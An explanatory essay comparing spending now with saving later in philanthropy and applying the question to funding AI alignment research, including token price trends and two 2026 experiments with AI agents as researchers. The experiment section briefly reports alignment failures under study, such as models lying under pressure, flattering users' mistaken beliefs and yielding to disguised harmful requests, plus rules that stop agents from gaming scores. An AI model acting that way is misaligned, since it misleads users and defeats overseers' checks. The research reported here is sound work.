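# Spending now or saving for later in alignment research: the reasoning borrowed from philanthropy

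## The choice in philanthropy between giving now and investing to give later

A donor can give money away today, or invest it and give a larger sum years from now, which philanthropists call investing to give. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in his will, to stay invested for 200 years. In 1990 Boston received $5 million and Philadelphia $2.3 million, according to the *Investing to give report* (2020) from the charity Founders Pledge. Boston received more than twice as much from the same starting sum over the same period, so a good deal depends on what happens to the money while it is invested.

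Most people find it odd for a private donor to invest money and give it later, but few object when universities and foundations keep their endowments and spend about 5% a year. Governments borrow to spend early on social programs, but a private donor who took out a loan to give more today would seem fanatical. In *When Should an Effective Altruist Donate?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) collects these comparisons and suspects that people simply accept whatever is customary. He writes for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out where a given amount of money or time does the most good. For them, when to give is part of that question, and borrowing to give is an option alongside giving now and saving.

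### The basic rule

Suppose a donor has $100,000 to give in cash to very poor people and could wait ten years before giving it. Her investments grow at a yearly rate, r. The cost of doing a fixed amount of good rises at a yearly rate, c, because her recipients get richer and each dollar helps them less. Each year there is also some chance, p, that the money never reaches them, because a crash wipes it out, a government seizes it, or she decides to spend it on herself. She does more good by waiting if r is greater than c plus p.

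That is a shorthand, accurate enough when the rates are small. The full comparison, after T years, is the expected good from waiting divided by the good from giving now:

((1 + r) × (1 − p) ÷ (1 + c))^T

*A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives realistic values for two of the three. Global stocks have returned about 5.2% a year after inflation over the last 125 years. Income at the tenth percentile of the world's population has grown by 2.62% a year over the last 35 years. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. Under that assumption, the cost of doing the same amount of good rises at the same rate as income.

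After ten years the donor's $100,000 has grown to about $166,000 in today's prices. The cost of a given benefit has risen by about 30%, so her money does roughly 28% more good than it would have done at the start. This ignores p, the yearly chance of losing the money. If p is 1%, the money has about a 90% chance of surviving the decade, and her expected gain shrinks to 16%. If p is 3%, she expects to do about 5% less good than if she had given at once. The two options break even when p is about 2.5%, and a plan that depends on one person's resolve or one institution's health could plausibly carry that much risk.

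### What changes while a donor waits

Most of the disagreement is about c, the change in the cost of doing good over time. That cost can rise because people solve the easy problems first, or fall because they invent new remedies and learn which old ones work.

MacAskill thinks that, on balance, opportunities to give are getting worse. Average income per person rose from $5,410 to $15,500 between 1990 and 2015, and the number of people in extreme poverty fell by almost half. The great philanthropic successes he cites are decades old: the short-stemmed wheat behind the Green Revolution, the contraceptive pill and the end of smallpox. Smallpox eradication cost about $27 for each life saved, a price nobody expects to find again. Some evidence points the other way. In the discussion under *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, one participant worried that the best charities will run out of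 ways to use more money, and another answered with the record of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. In 2015 GiveWell rated three charities at five to ten times the effect of plain cash gifts, and by 2018 it rated seven at five to fifteen times. This is one evaluator's judgment over a few years, but it doesn't suggest that good opportunities are running out.

Even if the typical opportunity gets worse, a donor may do better by waiting for an unusually good one. MacAskill calls this "watch then pounce" and illustrates it with a small model. The best gift available now has a value of 1, which falls by 20% each year in which nothing better appears. Each year there is also a 10% chance that an opportunity twice as good as today's best appears. A donor who waits up to seven years has a 52% chance of seeing it, and that chance alone is worth 0.52 × 2 = 1.04, slightly more than giving at once.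 Longer waits do better still. The model leaves out investment returns, which would favor waiting, and the risk of losing the money, which would favor giving now. It shows only that a decline in the typical opportunity is not, by itself, enough reason to give now.

In MacAskill's view, gains in knowledge matter more than financial growth because charities differ so much in how much good they do per dollar. He compares the roughly $3,500 it costs to save a life by distributing bednets against malaria with the roughly $7 million the US government spends to save one more life at home. Money invested for thirty years at 5% grows 4.3-fold, whereas learning that one has been funding the wrong thing can multiply a donor's impact by hundreds. He therefore guesses that financial growth, the part people usually calculate, is the least important part of the question. A change in the donor's values can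 matter as much as new knowledge. He would defer to an older self who had reflected carefully, but not to one who had merely grown rich and found reasons to keep the money, which would be value drift (a change over time away from the original purpose).

He sets aside tax and weakness of will as minor, since a donor can use a donor-advised fund, an account that brings the tax relief at once and can pay out only to registered charities. He then scores the six remaining considerations from 1 (give now) to 7 (give later), with a total of 24 meaning indifference, and warns readers not to put much trust in the total. Weighting the six equally cannot be right if some matter by a factor of hundreds and others by a factor of four.

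Philip Trammell, an economist who worked on the question at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, puts even more weight on learning. In *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (Trammell, 2018), he wrote that it "should swamp all else". He argued that nobody can yet forecast the long-run effects of a gift, so charity today is about as likely to do harm as good, and a donor should wait or pay for research into what to fund. An interview with him, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), gives the example of a donor two hundred years ago, who could not have chosen bednets because there were none and no one knew about germs.

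One objection to waiting for better information is that someone has to produce it. Founders Pledge separates exogenous learning, which happens whether or not a donor gives, from endogenous learning, which her own gifts bring about by paying for research or trials. Only exogenous learning is a reason to wait. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum summary of Founders Pledge's *Investing to give*, a reader asked why a donor who expects valuable insights in ten years should not pay to have them sooner. The answer was that some insights have to come before others, that other people may pay for them anyway, and that a young field cannot turn a large influx of money into results until it has trained enough researchers. These claims about how fast research can go will hold in some fields and not in others.

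### Other people's impatience

Trammell's other argument does not depend on learning. It starts from what determines interest rates. Suppose that investors can earn 7% a year and that the cost of buying the same amount of wellbeing rises 5% a year because people are getting richer. If investors cared about next year's wellbeing as much as this year's, they would save more until the two rates were equal. The gap remains because they discount future wellbeing by about 2% a year simply for coming later. Economists call this pure time preference.

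A patient philanthropist values a benefit equally whenever it occurs. She earns the full 7% at market rates set by impatient people, and each year of waiting lets her do about 2% more good. Trammell illustrates this with land. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as buying the same plot outright, so a patient buyer can pay the remaining 10% to own the plot for all the years after the lease.

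Costs in some causes may be rising faster than 7%, as some people say of helping the world's poorest. Trammell argues that this can only be temporary, because donors can always do good by giving money to ordinary investors to spend on themselves. In the example, the cost of doing good that way rises at 5%. The cheapest way of doing good cannot stay more expensive than this one forever, so over a long enough period the cost of doing good cannot rise faster than 5% on average, and a fund that earns 7% must eventually do more good than giving now.

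In an interview, Trammell calculated that with returns of 4.4% and incomes growing at 2%, a donor would have to wait 279 years before a gift to rich investors of the future did more good than a gift to the poorest people today. He used the figure to put a limit on the counterargument, not to recommend such a gift. The limit shows that the impatience argument gives very little guidance on whether to give or invest in any particular decade.

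The 2% may not reflect impatience. A commenter on the 2018 post noted that financial advisers ask clients about their risk tolerance but never about their impatience, and some economists think that what looks like impatience is mostly uncertainty about whether future payoffs will arrive. Trammell called this the most likely way for his argument to fail, though he thinks the balance of evidence favors real impatience. Part of the return on shares is certainly payment for risk, and a donor who earns that part also bears the risk.

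Trammell's argument covers only a donor who will spend money to raise people's welfare at around the time of spending. After readers objected, he edited the post to make clear that it does not cover money for research. His later paper, *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020), goes further in favor of waiting. It concludes that, on standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances, especially when less patient funders are already paying for the same cause.

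### An estimate for ten years

Founders Pledge tried to put numbers on the question for an ordinary horizon. Its researchers imagined a member named Mary who has $1 million, cares about people regardless of where or when they live, and will accept a high chance of failure in return for a large possible benefit. She can give now or put the money in stock index funds for ten years. They multiplied three factors:

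- financial returns, or how much the money grows;
- persistence, or how far the money still goes to high-impact work after ten years;
- the difference in cost-effectiveness between the best gifts that Founders Pledge could find then and now.

This applies the basic rule with r, p and c each compounded over a decade. The researchers estimated that Mary does nine times as much good on average by waiting as by giving at once, with a 90% range from 0.1 to nearly 40 times. They gave her a 70% chance of doing more good by waiting.

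The ninefold average gain and the 70% chance that waiting beats giving now have different causes. Shares have typically doubled an investor's money in ten years, before inflation, which is why waiting wins more often than not, but that growth cannot produce a ninefold gain. If the financial factor is about two and persistence is at most one, the change in cost-effectiveness has to average more than four. The estimate for that factor relied heavily on a survey of experts, many of whom saw a meaningful chance that learning would make gifts more than ten times as effective. Founders Pledge acknowledges that the experts were not unanimous, that the survey had important limitations, and that cost-effectiveness is both the most important factor and the most uncertain one. A donor who thinks a tenfold discovery is unlikely should expect an average gain much smaller than ninefold.

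The same model gave lower estimates for causes that are already better understood. For helping people alive today, the average ratio was 2.1, with a 50% chance that waiting is better. For reducing animal suffering, it was 4.2, with a 60% chance. Persistence mattered least because the researchers assumed that a well-designed fund with a legal duty to pay out to charities could avoid most of the danger.

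Two qualifications matter when applying this result elsewhere. First, ten years was an arbitrary choice, and a donor who waits can still give in any later year. So a ratio above 1 is a reason to wait, but a ratio below 1 is not quite a reason to give now, because giving at some other date might do better. Second, the advice is for individuals. Founders Pledge thinks it weakens for budgets above $100 million, because each further dollar a funder that large spends in one year achieves less than the one before. Founders Pledge was confident enough in the result to launch a Patient Philanthropy Fund for its members in December 2021.

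### Gifts that pay off later

Some gifts are hard to classify as either giving now or investing to give later because, as advocates of giving now have long pointed out, charity has returns of its own. Studies have put the yearly return on an iron roof for a poor family at anywhere from 7% to 48%, and on unconditional cash gifts at 30% to 39%, well above the stock market. MacAskill rejects the comparison because an investor can put each year's gains into whatever earns most, while a donor cannot reinvest gains that belong to the family. He argues that as the benefits spread through the economy, they end up growing at about the pace of the world economy, which he puts at 2.25% a year. He treats the extra benefit as a fixed bonus that comes with the gift whenever the donor makes it.

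He makes an exception where the gains come back to the cause. Giving What We Can, which he cofounded, asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. It estimated that each dollar it received led to $6 for those charities at the low end, with a best guess of $100. Some of the money it raised came back to pay for more fundraising. Founders Pledge reports $26 in donations for each dollar of its own costs in 2024, including $16 to organizations it recommends. Both organizations calculated their own figures, and the Founders Pledge ratio counts all donations that passed through it, some of which donors may well have given anyway.

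Founders Pledge calls a gift investment-like if its main effect is to make more money or more people available for the best opportunities later. Examples include funding an organization's early years and training people who will be able to do the work when it is most needed. The donor has given now in the ordinary sense, but for the purposes of the rule she has invested, and she should compare the return with what shares would have earned her. Founders Pledge left these gifts out of the estimate for Mary, and thinks they could match or beat the stock market even over long periods, because they benefit from exogenous learning just as savings do. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on...*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several that a very patient funder might still pay for today, such as efforts to improve education, make political debate healthier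 and reduce corruption. It suggests that such a funder would probably limit current spending to the best opportunities rather than stop it. The supply of good investment-like gifts is limited, though, because other donors want them too.

### Bouchard's objections

In December 2025, Yarrow Bouchard argued against patient philanthropy in a short essay on the same forum (Bouchard 2025, *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*). Patient philanthropy is a form of investing to give in which the money may stay invested for a century or more.

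In Bouchard's rational preference argument, a donor has $10 billion. She can give it to poor people now, and they can invest it in an index fund at 7% and have $8.68 trillion in 2126. Or she can invest it in the same fund herself and give them the $8.68 trillion in 2126. The recipients gain nothing from her holding the money. If they would instead spend it on food and medicine, then that is what they prefer, and a foundation that overrides them is being paternalistic.

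Trammell replied under the essay a few weeks later. His argument assumes that people are impatient and care less about their descendants than about themselves. A donor, he wrote, should do what is best for people and their descendants, "which is to be more patient than they prefer". Another commenter added that many of the people a patient donor has in mind have not been born, and that money given to their grandparents will mostly not reach them. The disagreement is therefore a moral one, over whether living recipients may decide on behalf of later ones, and estimating the rate of return will not settle it. The essay's objection also does not apply to causes without a recipient who could hold the money, such as getting dogs out of shelters, an example given by a commenter named Jason.

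Bouchard's cost-effectiveness argument is that the price of saving a life could rise faster than an investment grows. GiveWell estimates that saving a life costs $3,000 to $5,500, so $10 billion saves at least 1,818,000 lives today. If in a hundred years the poorest countries are as rich as the United States is now, and saving a life there costs the current American price of $7.5 million, then the $10 billion, grown to $8.68 trillion, would save 1,157,000 lives, 36% fewer.

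This result follows from the basic rule. A rise from $5,500 to $7.5 million in a century is about 7.5% a year, just above the 7% return, so waiting does slightly worse than giving now. But the result depends heavily on the inputs. At the 5.2% that shares around the world have actually returned, the same wait would save only about 212,000 lives, and if the poorest countries fail to catch up, waiting could be much better than giving now. Bouchard concedes that the comparison is highly sensitive to assumptions about growth. Trammell says his case allows that giving now may be better than waiting exactly a hundred years, since it implies only that some better date probably exists. That is consistent, but it doesn't much help a donor who has to choose a date.

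Bouchard also objects more broadly that arguments of this kind multiply numbers nobody can know, such as the chance that a foundation keeps to its purpose for a century or that governments ban such funds before then. This objection is hard to answer over a hundred years but weaker over ten, because donors can check the record of returns, prices and institutional survival. For most causes, donors are then left guessing only how much people will learn in the meantime.

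Donors have begun to ask the same question about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, even when the systems become very capable. Much of that work is writing code, running experiments on existing AI models and analyzing the results, and AI systems are getting better at all of these. If they come to do a large part of it cheaply, a dollar kept for a few years could buy far more research than a dollar spent today, regardless of investment returns.

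## What changes when the thing spent is research labor

Alignment research uses researchers' time and computing time as well as money, and neither can be saved from one year to the next the way money can. So before deciding to wait, a funder or researcher needs to know which resources she can save.

### What can be kept for later

A researcher can't save a year of work for later the way a donor can invest money. If she does nothing in 2026, she won't have two years' worth of hours in 2027.

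A researcher can use this year for something that adds to later work. The philosopher Toby Ord considered the options in a 2014 piece for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford. Hours spent earning money to invest might buy twice as much labor two or three decades later. Training is useful for the rest of a career, and an early hour of recruiting could bring in a hundred hours of other people's work. Ord thought it plausible that research on one specific risk is worth less than a tenth as much now as later, because people far from a problem easily work on the wrong part of it, while recruiting early could be worth ten times as much. He was thinking in decades, and the median expert in a survey at the time expected roughly human-level AI around 2040. Recruiting someone who needs several years to become useful is worth much less if AI may do the same work in five.

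*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, models how fast donors should spend. A reader asked in the comments what the model would imply for labor, which seemed scarcer than money. The author first replied that labor can be saved only by turning it into money and later back into labor, and that the second step may go badly if there are too few talented people to hire. The reader then explained that some labor goes into getting more people to work on AI. The author agreed that this resembles investing and tried some numbers. Suppose the field has 1% of the labor it needs, recruiting and training make that labor grow by 20% a year, and the median date for advanced AI (AI able to do nearly all research work) is 2050. The model then assigns all labor to recruiting and training until 2050, and only afterwards about 30% of each decade's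 labor to research.

Compound growth explains the result. Thirty years at 20% multiplies the starting labor about 237 times, from 1% of what the field needs to about 237%. But under this plan nobody does any alignment research until a date by which the model assumes a 50% chance that advanced AI has already arrived. The author wasn't sure the model treated labor correctly. The calculation also assumes that a trained person will be worth as much in 2050 as today, which is doubtful if AI systems learn to do the job.

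Computing time can't be stored either, since a chip left idle tonight doesn't run twice as fast tomorrow. A company can promise researchers computing time for later, but they then depend on the company to keep the promise. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to its new Superalignment team over the next four years. The team was to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that it never got close to that amount and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

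One of those people said nobody ever told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the computing time in the fourth. On the last reading, the team was in effect saving its computing time for later, and lost nearly all of it when OpenAI closed the team in the first year. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker has since reported that the team got around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

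Owning the chips is safer than relying on a promise of them. Ajeya Cotra, a senior adviser at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), described this option in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. A foundation could buy chips, rent them to businesses in ordinary times, and switch them to safety work once AI can do much of it. The foundation would still need a deal with an AI developer to run the newest models on them.

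### Why human time and money may call for opposite timing

Cotra said that more than 80% of her organization's grant money went to salaries for people, and that in a few years most of it might go to AI labor instead. We can compare the two by the price of an effective research hour, which is an hour of research work adjusted for quality, whether a person or an AI system does it. Suppose such an hour costs $100 today from a person and $10 in three years from an AI system.

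If the price of an hour of AI research falls from $100 to $10 over three years, a funder who saves $100 until then can buy ten hours of research instead of one, even if she earns nothing on the money. The same fall in price makes a researcher's time less valuable, because an hour of work she puts off for three years will replace only $10 worth of AI work instead of $100.

Economists and bloggers have made the two halves of this argument separately. *Why you should work much harder RIGHT NOW* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that if strong AI is going to lower the value of your skills, you should work more now because your pay today is high compared with your pay later. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that advanced AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), makes capital, meaning things like data centers and software and the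 money that pays for them, a more and more general substitute for human labor. Together the two arguments suggest that alignment researchers should work hard now while their funders hold money back. That is an inference, since the first argument is about wages and the second is about the economy as a whole.

The two pieces of advice also conflict. Researchers need salaries, and if every funder waited, nobody would pay the people who ought to be working now. A funder can still follow both by paying today's researchers as long as their work is worth more than the AI labor the same money would buy later, and saving the rest. Only the first piece of advice applies to a researcher who already has a salary.

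All of this assumes that AI replaces researchers rather than making them more productive. The two cases can be called additive and multiplicative, after the title of another post, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*. If AI labor only adds to human labor, an hour of a person's work in three years will get as much done as it does today, alongside many cheap hours of AI labor. If AI multiplies what people do, a researcher who directs a team of AI systems might get ten times as much done per hour as she does today, and she should spend more of her time now learning to do that. Marginal Revolution considers this case too, and advises people whose skills AI may make more valuable to invest in AI skills now. A commenter there compared them to the best carriage maker in Belgium when the automobile arrived, who could take every order while people still wanted carriages or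 learn to repair cars.

For now, the multiplying case looks closer to the truth for technical work. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra said AI was greatly speeding up her friends' safety research but helped much less with her own work of writing, talking to people and deciding on grants. She also expects AI systems to take over technical safety research early. The value of a researcher's time could therefore rise for some years and then fall, and the argument for working now applies only if the fall comes soon.

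### A deadline instead of a steady benefit

A gift to a poor family helps them around the time they receive it, whether that is now or in ten years. Alignment research, by contrast, aims to have enough knowledge ready by the time advanced AI arrives, and nobody knows when that will be.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* builds this aim into its model. Donors start with a fixed sum and choose how much to spend on research in each decade. Advanced AI arrives at an unknown date. If the research done by then reaches a required amount, which is also unknown, the AI is friendly. Otherwise, everyone dies. Money left over after a good outcome has some value in the model because donors can spend it on other things. In an earlier version, leftover money had no value, and the donors' best plan was to spend a much larger share of the budget each decade.

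The deadline weakens Trammell's case for patience, which holds only if funders can always spend later. An alignment funder who waits for the best year to spend may realize too late that it was two years before the deadline. Research finished after the deadline won't help her reach her goal, however patient she is.

An alignment result isn't more valuable just because it comes early. If advanced AI arrives in 2031, a finding from 2030 can count as much as one from 2026, unless the earlier one helped researchers do better work in between. An extra hour of research matters only because it might give the field enough knowledge when it would otherwise have had too little. If the field is far short of what it needs, or already well past it, the extra hour is worth very little.

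Time can also run out before the money does any good. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra said that the plan to use AI for safety research needs a period, which she called crunch time, when AI systems greatly speed up the work and people can still control them. She said this period would have to last at least six months or a year by default. If AI went from useful to far beyond human control in days or weeks, the plan would fail because nobody would have time to redirect money or machines.

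### The waiting ratio

For research labor it's better to split two parts of the philanthropic rule, the rising cost of doing good and the risk of losing the money. An hour of research can become cheaper and also less useful, and a funder can lose her chance either because time runs out or because she never manages to spend the money. The result is a product of five factors, the waiting ratio, which gives the expected research value of a dollar saved divided by that of a dollar spent now:

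waiting ratio = investment growth × (price now ÷ price later) × (value of a late hour ÷ value of an early hour) × chance there is still time × chance the money reaches research

A ratio above 1 favors waiting. The factors need a little care:

- Investment growth is what a saved dollar has become by the later date, so a dollar that grows by half counts as 1.5.
- The two prices are for an effective research hour. The price now is for the best mix a funder can buy today, which already includes some AI labor. Cotra's organization already paid for AI subscriptions for many of its grantees.
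- The value of an hour means its contribution to having enough knowledge by the deadline. Early hours are worth more if they guide the later ones. Late hours can be worth more if researchers understand the problem better by then, as Ord expected.
- There is still time if advanced AI has not yet put the outcome beyond anyone's influence, and if the window is long enough to spend in.
- The last factor is the chance, supposing there is still time, that the money pays for alignment research at all. A foundation may hesitate too long, or find that developers won't sell it their best AI systems.

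In a three-year example with invented numbers, a saved dollar grows by 20% a year to $1.73. The price of an effective research hour falls tenfold, so the saved money buys as much research as $17.28 would today. A late hour is worth only a fifth of an early one, which reduces the value to $3.46. A 70% chance that it is not too late reduces it to $2.42, and a 50% chance that the money reaches research reduces it to $1.21. In expectation, a saved dollar does about 21% more good than a dollar spent now.

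The margin is thin, since lowering any single factor by 17% would bring the ratio to 1. That would happen if the money grew by 12.6% a year instead of 20%, or if an early hour were worth six late ones instead of five. If an early hour is worth ten late ones, the ratio halves to 0.60 and she should spend now. At the 5.2% a year that global stocks have returned after inflation, the ratio is 0.81, so a funder with an ordinary portfolio should spend now even though research is about to become ten times cheaper.

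The two chances multiply to 35%, which is the same as losing about 30% of the money every year for three years. In the example of gifts to very poor people, a 2.5% yearly risk was enough to cancel the gain from waiting. The risk here is twelve times as large, so only a very steep fall in the price of research could make up for it.

With the same numbers, the result is different for a researcher's labor. If she puts off an hour of work for three years, the hour doesn't grow and the lower price doesn't help her. A late hour is worth a fifth of an early one and has a 70% chance of coming in time, so the postponed hour is worth 0.14 of an hour worked now. This overstates the value of waiting, because it leaves out the chance that she will have changed jobs by then. To break even, she would have to become about seven times as productive. If AI does multiply her output by ten, the postponed hour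 is worth 1.4 hours worked now, and she would do better to spend the present on training.

People who expect advanced AI soon will put a lower number on the fourth factor, the chance that there is still time in three years. If that chance is 40% instead of 70%, the ratio drops to 0.69. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* starts from short timelines and reaches a similar conclusion. It proposes that funders put $1 billion to $50 billion a year into AI safety over the next two to three years, partly by paying for automated labor, rather than wait for that labor to get much cheaper.

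### Averages that mislead

A funder is uncertain about all of these factors, and her estimate depends on how she averages over the possibilities. For the price, she should average the number of hours a dollar buys, not the price itself. If a future hour is equally likely to cost the same as today or a nineteenth as much, the money that buys one hour today will later buy either one hour or nineteen, which is ten on average. The average price falls by less than half, so using it would suggest that the same money buys fewer than two hours.

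Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer when two factors move together. Cotra pointed out that AI labor may be very expensive when funders most want it, because developers could use the same chips to train more powerful systems. She suggested hedging with shares in Nvidia, which designs many of the chips, or in other companies exposed to AI. Those shares would probably rise if AI labor became expensive.

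Suppose a boom and a calm period are equally likely. In the boom, AI shares triple but research becomes only two times cheaper. In the calm, the shares stay flat and research becomes eighteen times cheaper. Compared with a dollar spent now, a saved dollar buys six times as much research in the boom and eighteen times as much in the calm, or twelve times as much on average. Multiplying the average growth of 2 by the average price factor of 10 would wrongly give twenty. With the other three factors unchanged, the ratio is 0.84 rather than 1.40. The hedge may still be worth having, since a funder whose money had not grown could buy only a third as much research in the boom. But a funder who saves for this reason is accepting less research on average in exchange for that protection.

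Even a correct ratio applies only to the next dollar, given what the funder and everyone else already plan to spend. A result of 1.21 means she should save a little more than she had planned, but it doesn't show whether she should save the whole budget. As she moves money from now to later, she has to give up better and better projects today, and each extra hour of later research adds less. The ratio therefore falls, and she has saved enough when it reaches 1.

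## The falling cost of research labor

The three-year example assumed that research would become ten times cheaper. Without that fall in price, the waiting ratio would have been 0.12 instead of 1.21, so the case for waiting depends on whether a similar fall happens. It requires that AI research work keeps getting cheaper, that it can replace the work of human researchers, and that funders can buy it when they need it.

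### Tokens, tasks and the best models

AI developers charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. A task may take thousands or millions of tokens, so its price depends on both the number of tokens used and the price of each. It also depends on whether the buyer needs the best model on the market or just one that is good enough.

The price of a token has fallen fastest. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, recorded the token price of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on a test. In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 33% of PhD-level science questions in one test correctly and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 got 53% right and cost 12 cents per million. Epoch estimated that the price of GPT-4's performance on these questions fell 40-fold a year. For other tests and scores, the yearly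 fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The data stop in early 2025, and Epoch warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

Cheaper tokens save less money if models use more of them, and many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the cost of whole test runs, multiplying the number of tokens each model used by their price at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. The paper estimates that better algorithms account for about a threefold yearly gain, and cheaper hardware and competition for the rest. Of its three tests, the software engineering one is closest to research work. The estimated cost on that test fell 4.7-fold a year, but the estimate is based on only 13 data points, and its margin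 of error is wide enough that the cost may not have fallen at all.

The cost of running the best available model on the same tests instead rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Both trends can be true at once. If running a model becomes ten times cheaper, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, the best performance costs ten times as much as before.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower fall. Zhu built a price index like those statisticians use for computers, comparing all the models on sale and adjusting for their capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The whole fall came in 2025, in steps, as developers released better models at about the price of the old ones. Zhu's data do not establish that the price of a finished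 task fell.

Over three years, research would become 4.6 times cheaper if prices fell by 40% a year, and 125 times cheaper if they fell fivefold a year. The waiting ratio in the three-year example would be 0.56 at the first rate and 15 at the second, so a funder who picks the wrong price series will get the wrong answer.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch and Gundlach's team follow the cheapest model that can do a given job, while Zhu averages over everything on sale, including models that a careful buyer would avoid. The cheapest adequate model is the better guide for a funder. But this explains only part of the gap, since even the cheapest of the more capable models in Zhu's data became only 37% to 57% cheaper a year, depending on Zhu's cutoff for capability. Prices may have fallen more slowly after early 2025, but Epoch AI reported in September 2026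 that the price of AI was still falling 13-fold a year. Zhu notes that this kind of estimate, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, covers the cost of completing tasks since 2023. Zhu's index can't be used to test it because the index has task data for only 14 of the 87 models on their cost frontier.

The prices businesses actually pay are harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported in September on data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, in which the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents, or about 41%. But from early August to September, the share of usage going to the most advanced models dropped from 53% to 45%, so some of the saving came from buying weaker models rather than paying less for the same work.

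Average costs also don't predict the cost of a single research project well. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examined AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, on coding problems. An agent repeatedly sends the model everything it has gathered so far, so most of its tokens are old input that must be paid for again. Costs varied widely between problems and between runs of the same problem, and runs that used more tokens did not succeed more often.

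For a funder, the most important distinction is between work that today's AI can do and work that only a future model can do. The first will probably keep getting cheaper, at a rate somewhere between Zhu's and Epoch's. The second will at first require paying for the best models, whose price has been rising. A funder who saves until AI can do the hardest parts of alignment research may have to pay a lot for them at first, or wait longer for the price to fall, with less time left before advanced AI arrives.

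### How much research AI can take over

Two experiments published in the summer of 2026 tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as a researcher. It did very well in one and badly in the other.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behavior out of other models. The work came from Anthropic and its fellowship program, with one collaborator at Berkeley. The team chose ten alignment failures, such as lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief and giving in to disguised requests for harmful help. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model on one chip, received a score and tried again. It could also see the other agents' methods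 and scores.

The rules made it hard to get a good score by cheating. The agents never saw the test questions and could not make the small model copy a stronger one. The team rejected any method that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. To score well, a method had to improve the model on three to five tests at once, and the team hid one more test from the agents entirely.

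On the hidden test, the top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, the team asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each designing a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

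Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, while they pay human researchers $150 an hour. An hour of AI work is therefore about 37 times cheaper, but the gap is smaller for a finished result. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, while one human idea cost up to $1,200, roughly nine times as much. The $130 excludes the cost of the chips for the training runs and the time people spent choosing and checking the tests.

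The comparison also favors the agents. They had roughly 150 scored attempts, so their best result is partly due to luck, while the human researchers had one attempt each without seeing any results. The team says the comparison isn't direct, and sees the result as evidence for a division of labor in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

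A further trial came closer to what funders hope to buy, help from today's AI in aligning the next model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tried more than 50 sets of training examples, and the best one brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of its behavior. The released version, after the full training, scored 72%. The audit covered only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was working on, so the result doesn't mean a few thousand examples could replace the rest of the training.

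In the other experiment, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the agents had no score to raise. The team found two groups of researchers who had submitted unpublished papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It gave an agent each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models, further credit for chips and full web access. The agent had to write a paper good enough for the conference, and the original authors reviewed it.

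The agents did all the engineering without help, but human reviewers clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas close to the ones the original researchers pursued, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never seriously changed direction. They also had other AI systems review their drafts over dozens of rounds. None of these reviews recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings.

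Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same problems. Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, but that preference doesn't explain why an agent ignored objections from its own reviewers.

The agents did well when a computer could quickly check whether they had succeeded, and badly when they had to judge that for themselves. Alignment research involves both kinds of work. Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to open-ended work that is hard to supervise, such as finding information that a model has but leaves out of its answers. They also point out that a new or rare failure has no test, so the agents have no result to improve.

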